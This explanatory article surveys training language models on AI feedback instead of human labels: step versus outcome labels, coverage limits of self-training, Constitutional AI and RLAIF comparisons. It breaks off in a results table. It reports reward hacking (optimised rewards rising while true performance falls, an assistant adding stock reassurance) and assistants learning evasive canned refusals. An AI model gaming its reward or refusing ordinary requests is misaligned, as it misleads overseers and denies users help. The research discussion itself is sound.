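# Learning from AI Feedback Instead of Human Labels, and Its Limits in Multi-Step Reasoning

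## Human labels, AI labels and the limit at issue

Learning from AI feedback means training a language model on examples or judgments that a model supplies in place of people. A language model continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it learns most of what it knows by predicting the next token in huge quantities of existing text. Researchers call the model before a further round of training the base model. After only the first stage of training, a base model will continue a question as readily as answer it. Training it to answer takes extra data, which at first came mostly from people. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The contractors wrote sample answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked competing outputs for 33,000.

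Models now do much of this annotation work. *Large Language Models for Data Annotation and Synthesis* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists their outputs as responses, category labels, step-by-step rationales, choices between two answers, and written criticism. The survey distinguishes the annotator, which makes the labels, from the learner, which trains on them. One model can fill both roles, or a large model can label data for a small one. AI feedback, in the broad sense, is any training signal that a model produces in place of a human annotator.

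### One problem, four labels

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) presents GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems written by paid contractors. In one problem, Tyrion puts on a new face mask twice per outing and makes three outings a day, and the solver must find how many masks he uses in two days. He uses six a day, so the answer is 12.

A person can start by writing out the steps of a solution. The GSM8K contractors did this for every problem. They were told to explain as much as they could, and their solutions have two to eight steps. Such a sequence of steps from problem to final answer is called a reasoning trajectory (also a trace, rationale or chain of thought). The AI substitute for the person is a generator, a model that writes the solutions used for training and may also be the model later trained on them.

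An outcome label, which records only whether the final answer is correct, takes less work to produce. Once someone has established that a problem's answer is 12, for example, a program can check any number of solutions against this answer key. For computer code, unit tests can serve as an outside checker, a program that decides correctness without a language model's opinion. AI feedback is used when there is neither an answer key nor an outside checker. An AI judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs, can assess the answer, or the most common answer among many samples can replace the key.

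Outcome labels can miss faulty reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a solution to the mask problem from a model trained to reach right final answers. The solution correctly gets six masks a day, then multiplies six by two because "there are 2 days in a day", and arrives at 12. The outcome label is "correct". Step labels, which judge each intermediate step, would mark the first step correct and the second incorrect. The DeepMind team had annotators read the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and mark the first major mistake. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and everything from it onward as incorrect. To replace the annotator, a lab can use a stronger model to judge each step, or have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often it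 reaches the right final answer.

Finally, a person can look at two solutions and say which is better. If only one contains the two-days-in-a-day sentence, the choice is easy even though both end in 12. This is where AI feedback replaces human labels most directly, because an AI judge can read the same pair and choose. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes this as replacing P_human(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x), the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for prompt x, with P_AI(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x), the same probability for an AI judge. How well the second approximates the first has to be measured.

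### What training does with the labels

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate written solutions. Trainers give the model a problem and its solution, then adjust the model's parameters so that each token of the solution becomes more probable given the problem and the tokens before it. The procedure does not separate good solutions from bad ones, so whoever assembles the data has to do that beforehand.

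Preferences and verdicts usually feed a reward model, a model trained to predict the score that a human or AI judge would give. It reads a problem and an answer and puts out a number r. With preference data, the standard assumption is that answer A beats answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so a one-point lead means A should win about 73% of the time, and training moves the scores until these probabilities fit the choices that the judges made. With outcome labels, the reward model predicts whether a solution is right overall. With step labels it predicts whether each step is right, and some rule has to turn the step scores into one. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiply them. If the two steps of the bad mask solution scored 0.98 and 0.2, say, the whole would score just under 0.2, right answer or no.

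In reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions, something scores them, and trainers adjust the parameters to make high-scoring solutions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This requires no target text. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used at this stage had no human labels, because the reward model did the scoring. Lambert (2025), in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls their sequence of fine-tuning, reward model and reinforcement learning the canonical recipe. It is called RLHF when people supply the preferences and RLAIF when an AI judge does. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, an answer key or outside checker provides the reward.

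A reward model only approximates what its builders want, and hard enough optimisation exploits the differences. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the task better. Search alone can cause a similar problem. Cobbe and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of many sampled solutions, and accuracy rose with the number of samples up to 400, then began to fall. They attribute the fall to larger pools being more likely to contain a wrong solution that the reward model scores highly.

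### Counting what a model can solve

Since sampling is partly random, one attempt per problem says little about what a model can reach in several. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. Drawing exactly k samples per problem gives a noisy figure. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore draw a larger number n (200 in their case), count the c correct ones, and average this quantity over all problems:

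1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of k-sized selections that contain only wrong solutions, so one minus the fraction is the share with at least one right solution.

Suppose a model writes ten solutions to the mask problem and two are correct. Of the C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three of the ten, C(8, 3) = 56 miss both correct ones, so the estimate for pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. Using the observed success rate of 0.2 to compute 1 − 0.8³ gives 0.49 instead. Chen and colleagues show that this second method is biased. For k above one, its estimate is too low on average because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so random error in the estimate of p raises the average of (1 − p)^k and lowers the estimated pass rate.

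The results depend heavily on k, the number of samples per problem. Codex, the code-writing model in that paper, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher figure assumes an oracle that has the unit tests and uses them to pick out a working program. A later variant, Codex-S, reached 77.5% when samples were selected using the tests, but only 44.5% when the experimenters chose the sample with the highest average log-probability per token. Codex-S often generated a correct program that selection by its own probabilities missed.

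Coverage is the set of problems that a model solves at least once within a fixed number of samples. It can shrink while single-try accuracy grows. When Cobbe and colleagues kept fine-tuning a model on the same problems, its single-try accuracy improved more or less steadily, but its coverage over a hundred samples peaked within the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. In mathematics, "correct" generally means that the final answer matches, so the two-days-in-a-day solution counts as a success.

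### Why labs wanted the substitution

AI labels are much cheaper than human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that an AI preference between two summaries costs $0.06, including asking twice with the order swapped, and a human one $0.67. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the cost of training annotators, the premium for experts and the work of setting up the AI labelling. The gap has since widened. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of an AI preference below a cent. Human labour costs about the same from year to year, while models get better and cheaper. Human data also takes time to collect. Lambert still thinks it is needed, however. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but have a lot of it. Companies still treat good human data as an advantage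 over their rivals.

Some problems have solutions that few people can judge. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models check solutions to frontier mathematics, used mathematical experts as annotators, most of them with advanced graduate training, and they had official solutions to work from. Labelling the steps still took over 500 hours and three rounds of review. The cost of such labelling can't be estimated from the rates paid to crowd workers for comparing summaries.

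Human labels aren't fully reliable either, even for school arithmetic. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their step annotations because the annotators disagreed too often or the problems were ambiguous. In one of their evaluations, 7.9% of solutions with correct answers counted as containing a bad step if both raters had to object, and 31.7% did if one objection was enough.

### Why step-by-step reasoning is the hard case

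Errors accumulate over a chain of steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will produce a flawless eight-step solution only about two times in three. Cobbe and colleagues observed that once a solution went wrong, it quickly became unrecoverable, because the models of the time had no mechanism for correcting themselves.

Checking only the final answer lets faulty reasoning through. Uesato and colleagues compared a model trained on final-answer checks with one trained on human-written solutions. Their final answers were wrong about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time. But among solutions with correct final answers, 19.8% of the first model's contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. Because of the wide disagreement between raters, the direction of this difference is more certain than its exact size. Step labels also improved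 final answers on harder material. Lightman and colleagues used reward models to choose among 100 sampled solutions to each of a set of recent science and mathematics exam questions. The model trained on step labels chose a correct solution for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on outcome labels.

Labs therefore had good reason to want step labels, but in 2023 they had no simple way to automate them. In the field's best-known human labelling project, the OpenAI team paid for 800,000 step labels, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The budget didn't cover repeating the data collection under controlled conditions, so for those comparisons the team used AI feedback, with its large reward model labelling the training data for smaller ones.

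The survey *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, January 2025) describes a shift from human annotation to automation. It rates human labels as high in quality but prohibitively expensive. In an intermediate approach, a model labels everything and people correct the poor results. The first automated method for labelling individual steps had a strong external model grade the steps of a weaker one. Later methods replaced the grade with sampled continuations, then organised the sampling as a tree search so that continuations could share their early steps. The process was then run in cycles, with each improved model producing the next batch of labels.

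The survey raises two concerns about automated annotation. It has had "limited validation", particularly for step-by-step reasoning, so training relies on labels that nobody has checked thoroughly enough. And where a stronger model does the labelling, the result is "ultimately constrained by the capabilities of the external model used". This second concern applies to labels that come from a model's own judgement. According to the same passage, sampled continuations let weaker models annotate data for training stronger ones.

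Later work bears on both reservations. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses step labels from an open model, QwQ-32B, to train models that search for documents and then answer questions. The research team labelled 50 trajectories by hand and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of the steps. In a separate audit by a frontier model, agreement beyond chance (kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.82 on answer steps and 0.12 on intermediate reasoning steps. The paper attributes the low figure to the labeller having to judge whether a passage of thinking adds "new useful information", which is partly a matter of taste. Reasoning steps also made up only a tenth of that audit. Still, agreement was lowest on these steps, which have no answer to compare with. *LeanPRM* (2026) replaces the labeller's opinion with step labels derived from Lean, a language in which a computer checks each inference of a proof, and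 uses them to train a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary prose.

The worry about the labelling model's capabilities also applies to models that criticise their own work. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that use language as feedback, argues that if an error comes from a gap in a model's knowledge, the model's own feedback cannot identify what is missing. The more general claim is that any reasoning a model writes for training cannot exceed that model's own ability.

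## Why a model's own solutions are bounded by what it can already do

The argument for a limit is that the training data comes from the model itself. The model samples solutions from its own probability distribution, a test discards the bad ones, and trainers adjust the model to make the remaining ones more probable. Because the test only removes solutions, every solution in the training set is one that the model could already produce. Training may make the model more reliable at what it already does, but if a problem needs a technique that appears in none of the samples, there is no example of that technique to reinforce.

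The idea that a model's own solutions are bounded by what it can already do conflates three claims. The accuracy claim is that solutions that pass the test are no more accurate than the generator that wrote them. The coverage claim is that training on these solutions doesn't enable the model to solve any problem that the generator never solves. The label claim is that the trained model is no better than the labels it learned from.

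### Filtering raises accuracy

Filtering a model's own solutions raises their accuracy if the judge does better than chance. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time, and an AI judge accepts 80% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, the judge accepts 24 right ones and 14 wrong ones, so 63% of those it accepts are right. A judge that accepts right and wrong solutions at the same rate would leave accuracy at 30%, and one that accepts wrong solutions more often would lower it. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the general condition that filtering raises accuracy when the weight a judge puts on a solution correlates positively with its correctness. The paper calls the gain in accuracy the generation–verification gap.

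To improve, the model still has to learn to imitate the filtered set. In the same analysis, training raises the model's accuracy by at least the gap minus the accuracy lost to imperfect imitation. That loss is often small, so the accuracy claim gives little reason to expect self-training to fail.

### Solutions that never appear

The coverage claim is harder to escape. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model produces solution y to problem x, and w(x, y) for the weight that the test gives that solution. In Song and colleagues' formulation, filtering replaces p with a new distribution:

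q(y | x) = p(y | x) · w(x, y) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all solutions, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Fine-tuning only on accepted solutions gives them a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the earlier model uses a weight that grows exponentially with the reward. In both cases, if p(y | x) is zero, q(y | x) is also zero, however large the weight.

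Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, work this out for a reward that is simply right or wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability c, and each right solution gets e^β times the weight of a wrong one, the new success rate is

e^β · c / (1 − c + e^β · c).

Every correct solution becomes more likely by the same factor, so a rare method stays just as rare relative to the common one.

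That formula describes an ideal update computed over the whole distribution. Real training draws only a few samples, and if each one succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in n samples is 1 − (1 − s)^n. The table compares three problems, using 16 samples for each and e^β = 9 for the ideal update.

| Success rate before training | Chance of a success in 16 samples | Success rate after the ideal update |
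|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.7% | 0.79 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 0.0009 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 |

In principle the update helps with the middle problem, but trainers who draw 16 samples at a time would need about 625 batches of attempts at it, on average, to get one success to learn from.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning method, shows what happens in the meantime. It scores each solution against the others in its group:

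A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here r_i is the reward for solution i, r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The result, A_i, is the solution's advantage. Each solution has a gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters to make that solution more probable. The update multiplies each gradient by the solution's advantage and adds up the results. With one success in 16, the successful solution has an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26, so the update strongly favours the successful solution. With no successes, every reward equals the average of zero, so all 16 advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call these zero-advantage groups in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*,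 and address them with a few worked solutions from a stronger teacher.

Training for longer on stored samples doesn't help either. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves that even an optimiser with perfect weights cannot recover solutions missing from the stored set. Drawing more samples only changes the chance that the set includes a given solution.

The zero in the last row of the table is an idealisation, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Language models normally give every possible next token some probability, so any finite solution has some chance of appearing. Testing can't establish a rate of zero either. After 8,192 failures in a row, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.00037, and a problem with a true rate of 0.0001 would produce that many straight failures 44% of the time. "Never solves" therefore means "doesn't solve within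 some number of samples".

### Why many steps make it worse

At 95% accuracy per step, again with independent errors, a 20-step solution is fully correct in only 36% of attempts. At 100 steps the figure is 0.6%, and at 200 it is below one in 25,000. Length alone can therefore move a problem from the top row of the table to the middle one. The calculation underestimates models that correct earlier mistakes as they go, but it shows how quickly fully correct solutions become rare as the number of steps grows.

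Suppose a perfect judge checks each step, rejects every wrong one, and lets the model retry once. A step now fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time, so 20 steps all succeed about 95% of the time. If the judge misses half the errors but raises no false alarms, each step comes out right with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.974, and all 20 succeed about 59% of the time. That closes more than a third of the gap between having no judge and having a perfect one.

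The benefit is larger on problems that the model almost never solves. If the model has a 50% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, it produces a fully correct solution about once in a million attempts. If a perfect judge checks each step and the model can retry until the step is right, it needs two tries per step on average, or 40 in all. An outcome label can't provide this saving because it arrives only after the last step.

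In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove a version of this contrast for a model that must produce one particular sequence of N tokens, with k choices for each. If the base model already has a reasonable chance of producing the sequence, outcome rewards are enough to raise that chance close to one. Outside that region, which they call the base model's support, the number of reward checks needed with outcome rewards can grow like k^N in the worst case. With a reward after every token, it grows like N × k. For 20 tokens and 10 choices, that is 10^20 against 200, ignoring factors that don't depend on length. In their small synthetic experiment, on problems where the base model started with almost no chance of success, step rewards raised the average and outcome rewards left it at zero.

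The theorem applies only to models in which just the final linear layer learns, and it assumes that each prompt has exactly one correct response and that a clear margin separates right tokens from wrong ones. Its lower bound is for worst-case instances. Real mathematics problems have many valid solutions, so a lucky success is more likely than in the theorem, and real step judges make mistakes, so step rewards are less useful. The theorem is good evidence that solution length is an obstacle to learning from outcome labels alone, but we can't use it to predict where a particular model will get stuck.

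Being able to restart from the middle of a solution also matters. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) constructs training problems that are easy for an algorithm that can sample the next token after any prefix, but far harder for one that must begin every sample from scratch. Training can also reinforce bad reasoning that leads to correct answers. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives simple constructions in which a weak base model sometimes reaches the right answer through a poor chain of steps. Outcome rewards reinforce that chain, and training can get permanently stuck on it.

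### Sharpening: getting out what is already there

Filtering a model's solutions with an answer key adds information from outside the model. Yet models also seem to improve when they judge their own work without a key. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain this as sharpening, in which training shifts probability towards the responses that the model itself scores most highly. The model becomes better at producing answers it could already recognise, but gains no new knowledge.

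The simplest score is the probability that the base model gives to a whole response. This is easy to compute for a response that already exists, but finding the response with the highest score can be very hard. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each position, often misses it. Suppose a solution can begin with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). After A there are ten equally likely continuations, so each solution that begins with A has probability 0.06. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9, so that solution has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a solution one-sixth as probable as the best one.

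To sharpen the model, trainers sample N responses to each prompt, keep the one with the highest score, and fine-tune on the responses they kept. Once the best response has more than half the total probability, greedy decoding will find it. The number of samples needed depends on a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of 1 / p(y* | x), where y* is the base model's most probable response to prompt x. A y* with probability 0.36 contributes about 3 to that average, and one with probability 0.0001 contributes 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and observes their probabilities needs a number of samples proportional to this coefficient.

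They tested the idea on seven models and six sets of tasks. Choosing the most probable of 50 samples beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task. The results against greedy decoding were mixed, though each model gained on at least one task. Fine-tuning on the chosen samples improved Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model, by 19% over its own greedy accuracy on competition mathematics, but by less than 2% on GSM8K. These figures come from the best checkpoint in each training run, so they probably overstate the gains somewhat.

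The probability a model assigns to a response is also an unreliable guide to quality, as the Codex-S results suggested. Short responses tend to get higher probabilities, and GPT-3.5 got worse at GSM8K as the number of samples grew, because the most probable responses left out the working.

Sharpening can make a model more accurate without any outside information, but it doesn't show that a model can learn solutions it couldn't already produce, because it trains the model toward a response to which the base model already assigns the highest probability. Where that response is wrong, sharpening makes the model more consistently wrong. Huang and colleagues show that the number of samples needed doesn't have to depend on coverage if the algorithm deliberately explores unfamiliar responses and the likelihoods of some responses are informative about others. For one simple class of linear models,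 such an algorithm needs exponentially fewer samples.

### What information theory rules out

The most general argument for a limit uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem about mutual information. The mutual information I(X; Z) is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. According to the inequality, processing data can't increase the information it carries about its source. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to self-training. Let X be the facts that make answers correct, and Z_t the model after t rounds. If each round trains only on the model's own output, then

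I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t).

An outside signal S, such as an answer key, loosens the bound:

I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t).

The extra term is the information the signal adds to what the model already contains, and it can be small. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit. On a problem the model solves with probability 0.3, it carries 0.88 bits on average. At a probability of 0.0001, it carries about 0.0015 bits, because the verdict is almost always "wrong", as expected. Verdicts therefore provide very little information on problems the model rarely solves, which are the ones it most needs to learn.

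Li and colleagues trained an AI judge in repeated rounds on its own earlier verdicts and had it infer for itself the criteria that responses should meet. The responses stayed the same throughout, but the judge accepted fewer of them each round until it rejected nearly all of them. Each round's criticisms looked plausible on their own. A fixed judge can't drift this way, so their definition of an outside signal includes fixed AI judges as well as answer keys.

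The same reasoning supports a narrow form of the label claim. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out that a successor trained only to match its predecessor's outputs will reproduce the predecessor if training works perfectly. Any difference comes from sampling or optimisation error, and nothing ensures that these errors are improvements. Their conclusion is more modest than the title, since they correct stronger formulations of the limit and accept that a system can get past it by testing its proposals against evidence, proofs or explicit programs.

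None of this contradicts sharpening, because mutual information is not a measure of accuracy. It counts what someone with unlimited computing power could extract from the model. The axioms of arithmetic fix the answer to a great many open questions, and a mathematician still learns something from a proof. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build this difference into a new measure. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they take the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the program and the bits needed to encode the data with its help:

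P* = argmin ( |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] )

In this formula, X is the data. The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can find in it. The second term measures what still looks random to that learner. Unlike Shannon information, both quantities can grow when a computer merely transforms existing data.

Finzi and colleagues demonstrate this with cellular automata, rows of on-or-off cells that a fixed rule updates according to each cell and its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 updates on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models learned rule 15 almost at once and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving, and this data had high epiplexity. The programs for the three rules are almost identical and equally short, so the learnable structure came from running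 them. In another experiment, a program generated sequences from a table of probabilities and then hid part of the table. Models trained on the sequences learned to infer the hidden part, which the generating program couldn't do and didn't need to.

So the data-processing inequality doesn't prevent a model from learning something useful from model-generated data, but the model may still learn nothing useful. Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner can absorb, whether or not that structure helps with a particular task, and computation can also produce nothing but apparent noise, as rule 30 does. Finzi and colleagues' best-known example, the game-playing system AlphaZero, learned chess from the rules and games against itself. The rules determine without error who won each game, so AlphaZero had a perfect outside checker in Li and colleagues' sense, whereas a language model that grades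 its own proofs has no comparable checker.

### Limits on the test itself

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no program that always finishes can accept every improvement to an AI system and reject everything else. The proof constructs a candidate system that runs the program on itself, then performs badly if the program accepts it and well if the program rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. Adding randomness to the program doesn't help.

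The impossibility result requires candidates that can run for an unlimited time and can contain the test that judges them. If running time is limited and the list of candidates is finite, a program can try them all, and the guarantee holds again. Comparing a finished solution with an answer key is a bounded task, so the result has little bearing on most training for mathematics. The paper's second construction is more relevant. It shows reward hacking across a chain of updates, each of which raises the score on the bounded test while true performance falls.

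### The premises that can fail

The case for a limit depends on four premises, and each of them fails in some real training systems.

One assumption behind this bound is that the model gets no outside information, which answer keys, unit tests, proof checkers and stronger teachers all provide. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found that demonstrated self-improvement was stronger where the checking signal was stronger. Formal verifiers ranked highest, and a model's unaided opinion of its own work ranked lowest. But a checker only judges solutions, so it can't help with a problem until the model produces something worth accepting, whereas a teacher's worked solution can.

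The derivation of the coverage claim also assumes no transfer between problems. It treats each problem's distribution as separate, although all of them depend on the same parameters. An update that makes a method more probable on the problem with a 0.3 success rate may also make it more probable on the problem with a rate of zero, even though the second problem contributed nothing to the update. Song and colleagues mention this possibility but did not observe it in their experiments, and no formula predicts how much transfer to expect.

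The claim about labels holds only if their errors do not cancel out. Suppose a judge reverses its verdict at random 20% of the time. Over many samples, right solutions still earn an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2, so training favors right solutions and the model can become more accurate than the judge. If the judge instead accepts "there are 2 days in a day" every time, the model learns to write it. Li and colleagues likewise distinguish unbiased noise, which averages out, from bias, which accumulates. Repeated verdicts help only if their errors are independent. A majority of five independent verdicts, each right 80% of the time, is right 94% of the time, but there is no gain if all five make the same mistakes, and labels from a single model are likely to share mistakes.

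The last premise is that the sampling budget is fixed. At a success rate of 0.0001, 16 samples will almost always all fail, but 30,000 samples will include a success 95% of the time. Training on that success raises the rate, so the next one takes fewer samples to find. At a success rate of one in a billion, a 95% chance of finding a success would require three billion samples for a single problem.

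## AI preferences in place of human ones: Constitutional AI and RLAIF

A choice between two chat replies has no answer key, so researchers can only evaluate an AI judge by comparing it with people. The coverage limit is also milder here than in mathematics, because a model that can write both harmful and harmless replies needs no new ability to learn to write the harmless ones. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained a chat assistant to avoid harm without any human labels identifying harmful outputs. Instead, people supplied a short list of written principles, which the team called a constitution.

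Constitutional AI grew out of problems with human labels. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the assistant learned to give canned refusals. One objectionable request could make it evasive for the rest of a conversation. Changing its behaviour also meant collecting new human labels, but with written principles the team could edit the list and have a model relabel the data.

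### Critique and revision

The supervised stage begins with a model trained through RLHF only to be helpful, so it complies with harmful requests. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and it answers that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they ask it to rewrite the reply, it advises against the hacking. The researchers pair the original question with the rewritten reply for training and leave out the steps in between.

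Each principle pairs a critique instruction with a matching revision instruction. The team wrote 16 principles, many of them similar, and drew one at random for each of four successive revisions. People trying to provoke harmful replies wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a model generated another 140,335 in imitation. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it helpful.

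The instructions change what the model is likely to write. It rarely declines the wifi request when asked directly, but readily does so after being told to look for harm. Fine-tuning on the resulting replies makes refusals common even without the instructions. Bai and colleagues give this as the main purpose of the stage, since it reduces the exploration needed during reinforcement learning.

The first revision usually removed most of the harm. A preference model trained on human labels gave each later revision a higher harmlessness score, but helpfulness scores fell. The critiques mattered less than the method's design would suggest. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated criticisms, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than the originals. Skipping the critique worked about as well for large models, though worse for small ones.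 Pushing the model towards caution in general seems to have been enough, even when its critique was wrong.

### Turning a comparison into a reward

In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model generates two replies to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model, usually one that has only been pretrained, receives the conversation, one principle and the two replies, marked (A) and (B). One such principle is to choose the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The researchers rescale the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next piece of text so that they add up to one. For instance, probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 become 0.75 and 0.25.

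The 0.75 is a soft label. A hard label would record only that A won. If t is the label for A, r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), training minimises

−t · log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − t) · log σ(r_B − r_A).

For a single pair, this loss is smallest when r_A − r_B = ln(t / (1 − t)). A label of 0.75 therefore trains the model to score A about 1.1 points above B. With a hard label of 1, no finite gap minimizes the loss, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones. They suspect this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that choices made with 75% confidence were right about 75% of the time.

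The team also had the judge reason in writing before it chose. This improved its accuracy, but the written reasoning usually stated which reply was better, so the judge's probabilities were close to 0% or 100% even for difficult pairs. The assistant trained on these labels learned to give more extreme replies. The team fixed this by limiting every probability to between 40% and 60%, which kept the target lead in any comparison to at most about 0.41 points.

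The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. After that, the procedure was the same as in RLHF. Crowdworkers compared the finished assistants and rated those trained on AI harmlessness labels as more harmless than those trained on human ones. The assistants trained on AI labels were also almost never evasive.

This result is weak evidence about how AI labels compare with human ones. The human harmlessness labels came from the period when crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies, but the evaluators in the new tests were told to prefer replies that explained their objections. They therefore marked the RLHF assistant down for evasiveness it had learned from its training labels.

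The AI-trained assistant also showed reward hacking. When trained for too long, it became too harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did using all 16 principles for the labels instead of one, which made the reward model more robust.

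### The human part, then and now

Only the harmlessness labels came from a model. People still supplied the helpfulness comparisons used to train the reward model and the helpful assistant that started the process. They also wrote the principles, the worked examples that showed the models how to critique and compare, and nearly a quarter of the harmful prompts. Crowdworkers judged the results. Bai and colleagues called their choice of principles fairly ad hoc and thought a wider group should eventually rewrite them.

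"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" tested whether a model could take over harmlessness labeling, using 438 comparisons that the researchers wrote themselves. Models had already passed 90% accuracy on the first 221, so the researchers added 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. Larger models picked the better response more often, especially when they reasoned first. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

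By 2026 the constitution had become mainly an explanation of the values Claude is meant to have and the reasons for them, with fixed rules kept for a few high-stakes cases (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). *Claude's Constitution* argues that narrow rules can generalise badly. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. Several Claude models are listed as authors, so even the principles no longer come only from humans.

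Anthropic describes using its constitution at various stages of training. Claude generates conversations to which the constitution might apply, replies that fit its values, and rankings of possible replies, all of which can be used to train later models. The rankings most resemble the 2022 comparisons. People still supply preferences too. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, the company hires crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the training summary for the next version in November. Neither the constitution's announcement nor the September training summary gives the proportions of human and AI preferences, so we can't tell from them how far AI preferences have replaced human ones.

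### Google's controlled comparison

To compare AI labels with human ones, researchers have to keep the rest of the training the same. Google's team did this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. All three had existing human preference data, which for the dialogue tasks came from Anthropic. The team trained one reward model on the human choices and another on the choices of an AI judge, PaLM 2 L, then used each to train a copy of the much smaller PaLM 2 XS.

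The judge's prompt contains instructions, the post or conversation, and two candidate answers, and ends with "Preferred Response=". The label comes from the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2", rescaled to add up to one. For most labels, the judge first wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers added this to the prompt before reading the probabilities. They repeated the procedure with the candidates in the opposite order and averaged the two results. If a judge gives a summary a probability of 0.3 when it comes first and 0.8 when it comes second, the label is 0.55.

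Human raters then ranked the outputs without knowing how the team had trained each model. The baseline was the same small model before reinforcement learning. Since raters often favour longer answers, the researchers also estimated what the win rates would have been at equal length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries at equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
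| RLAIF against baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
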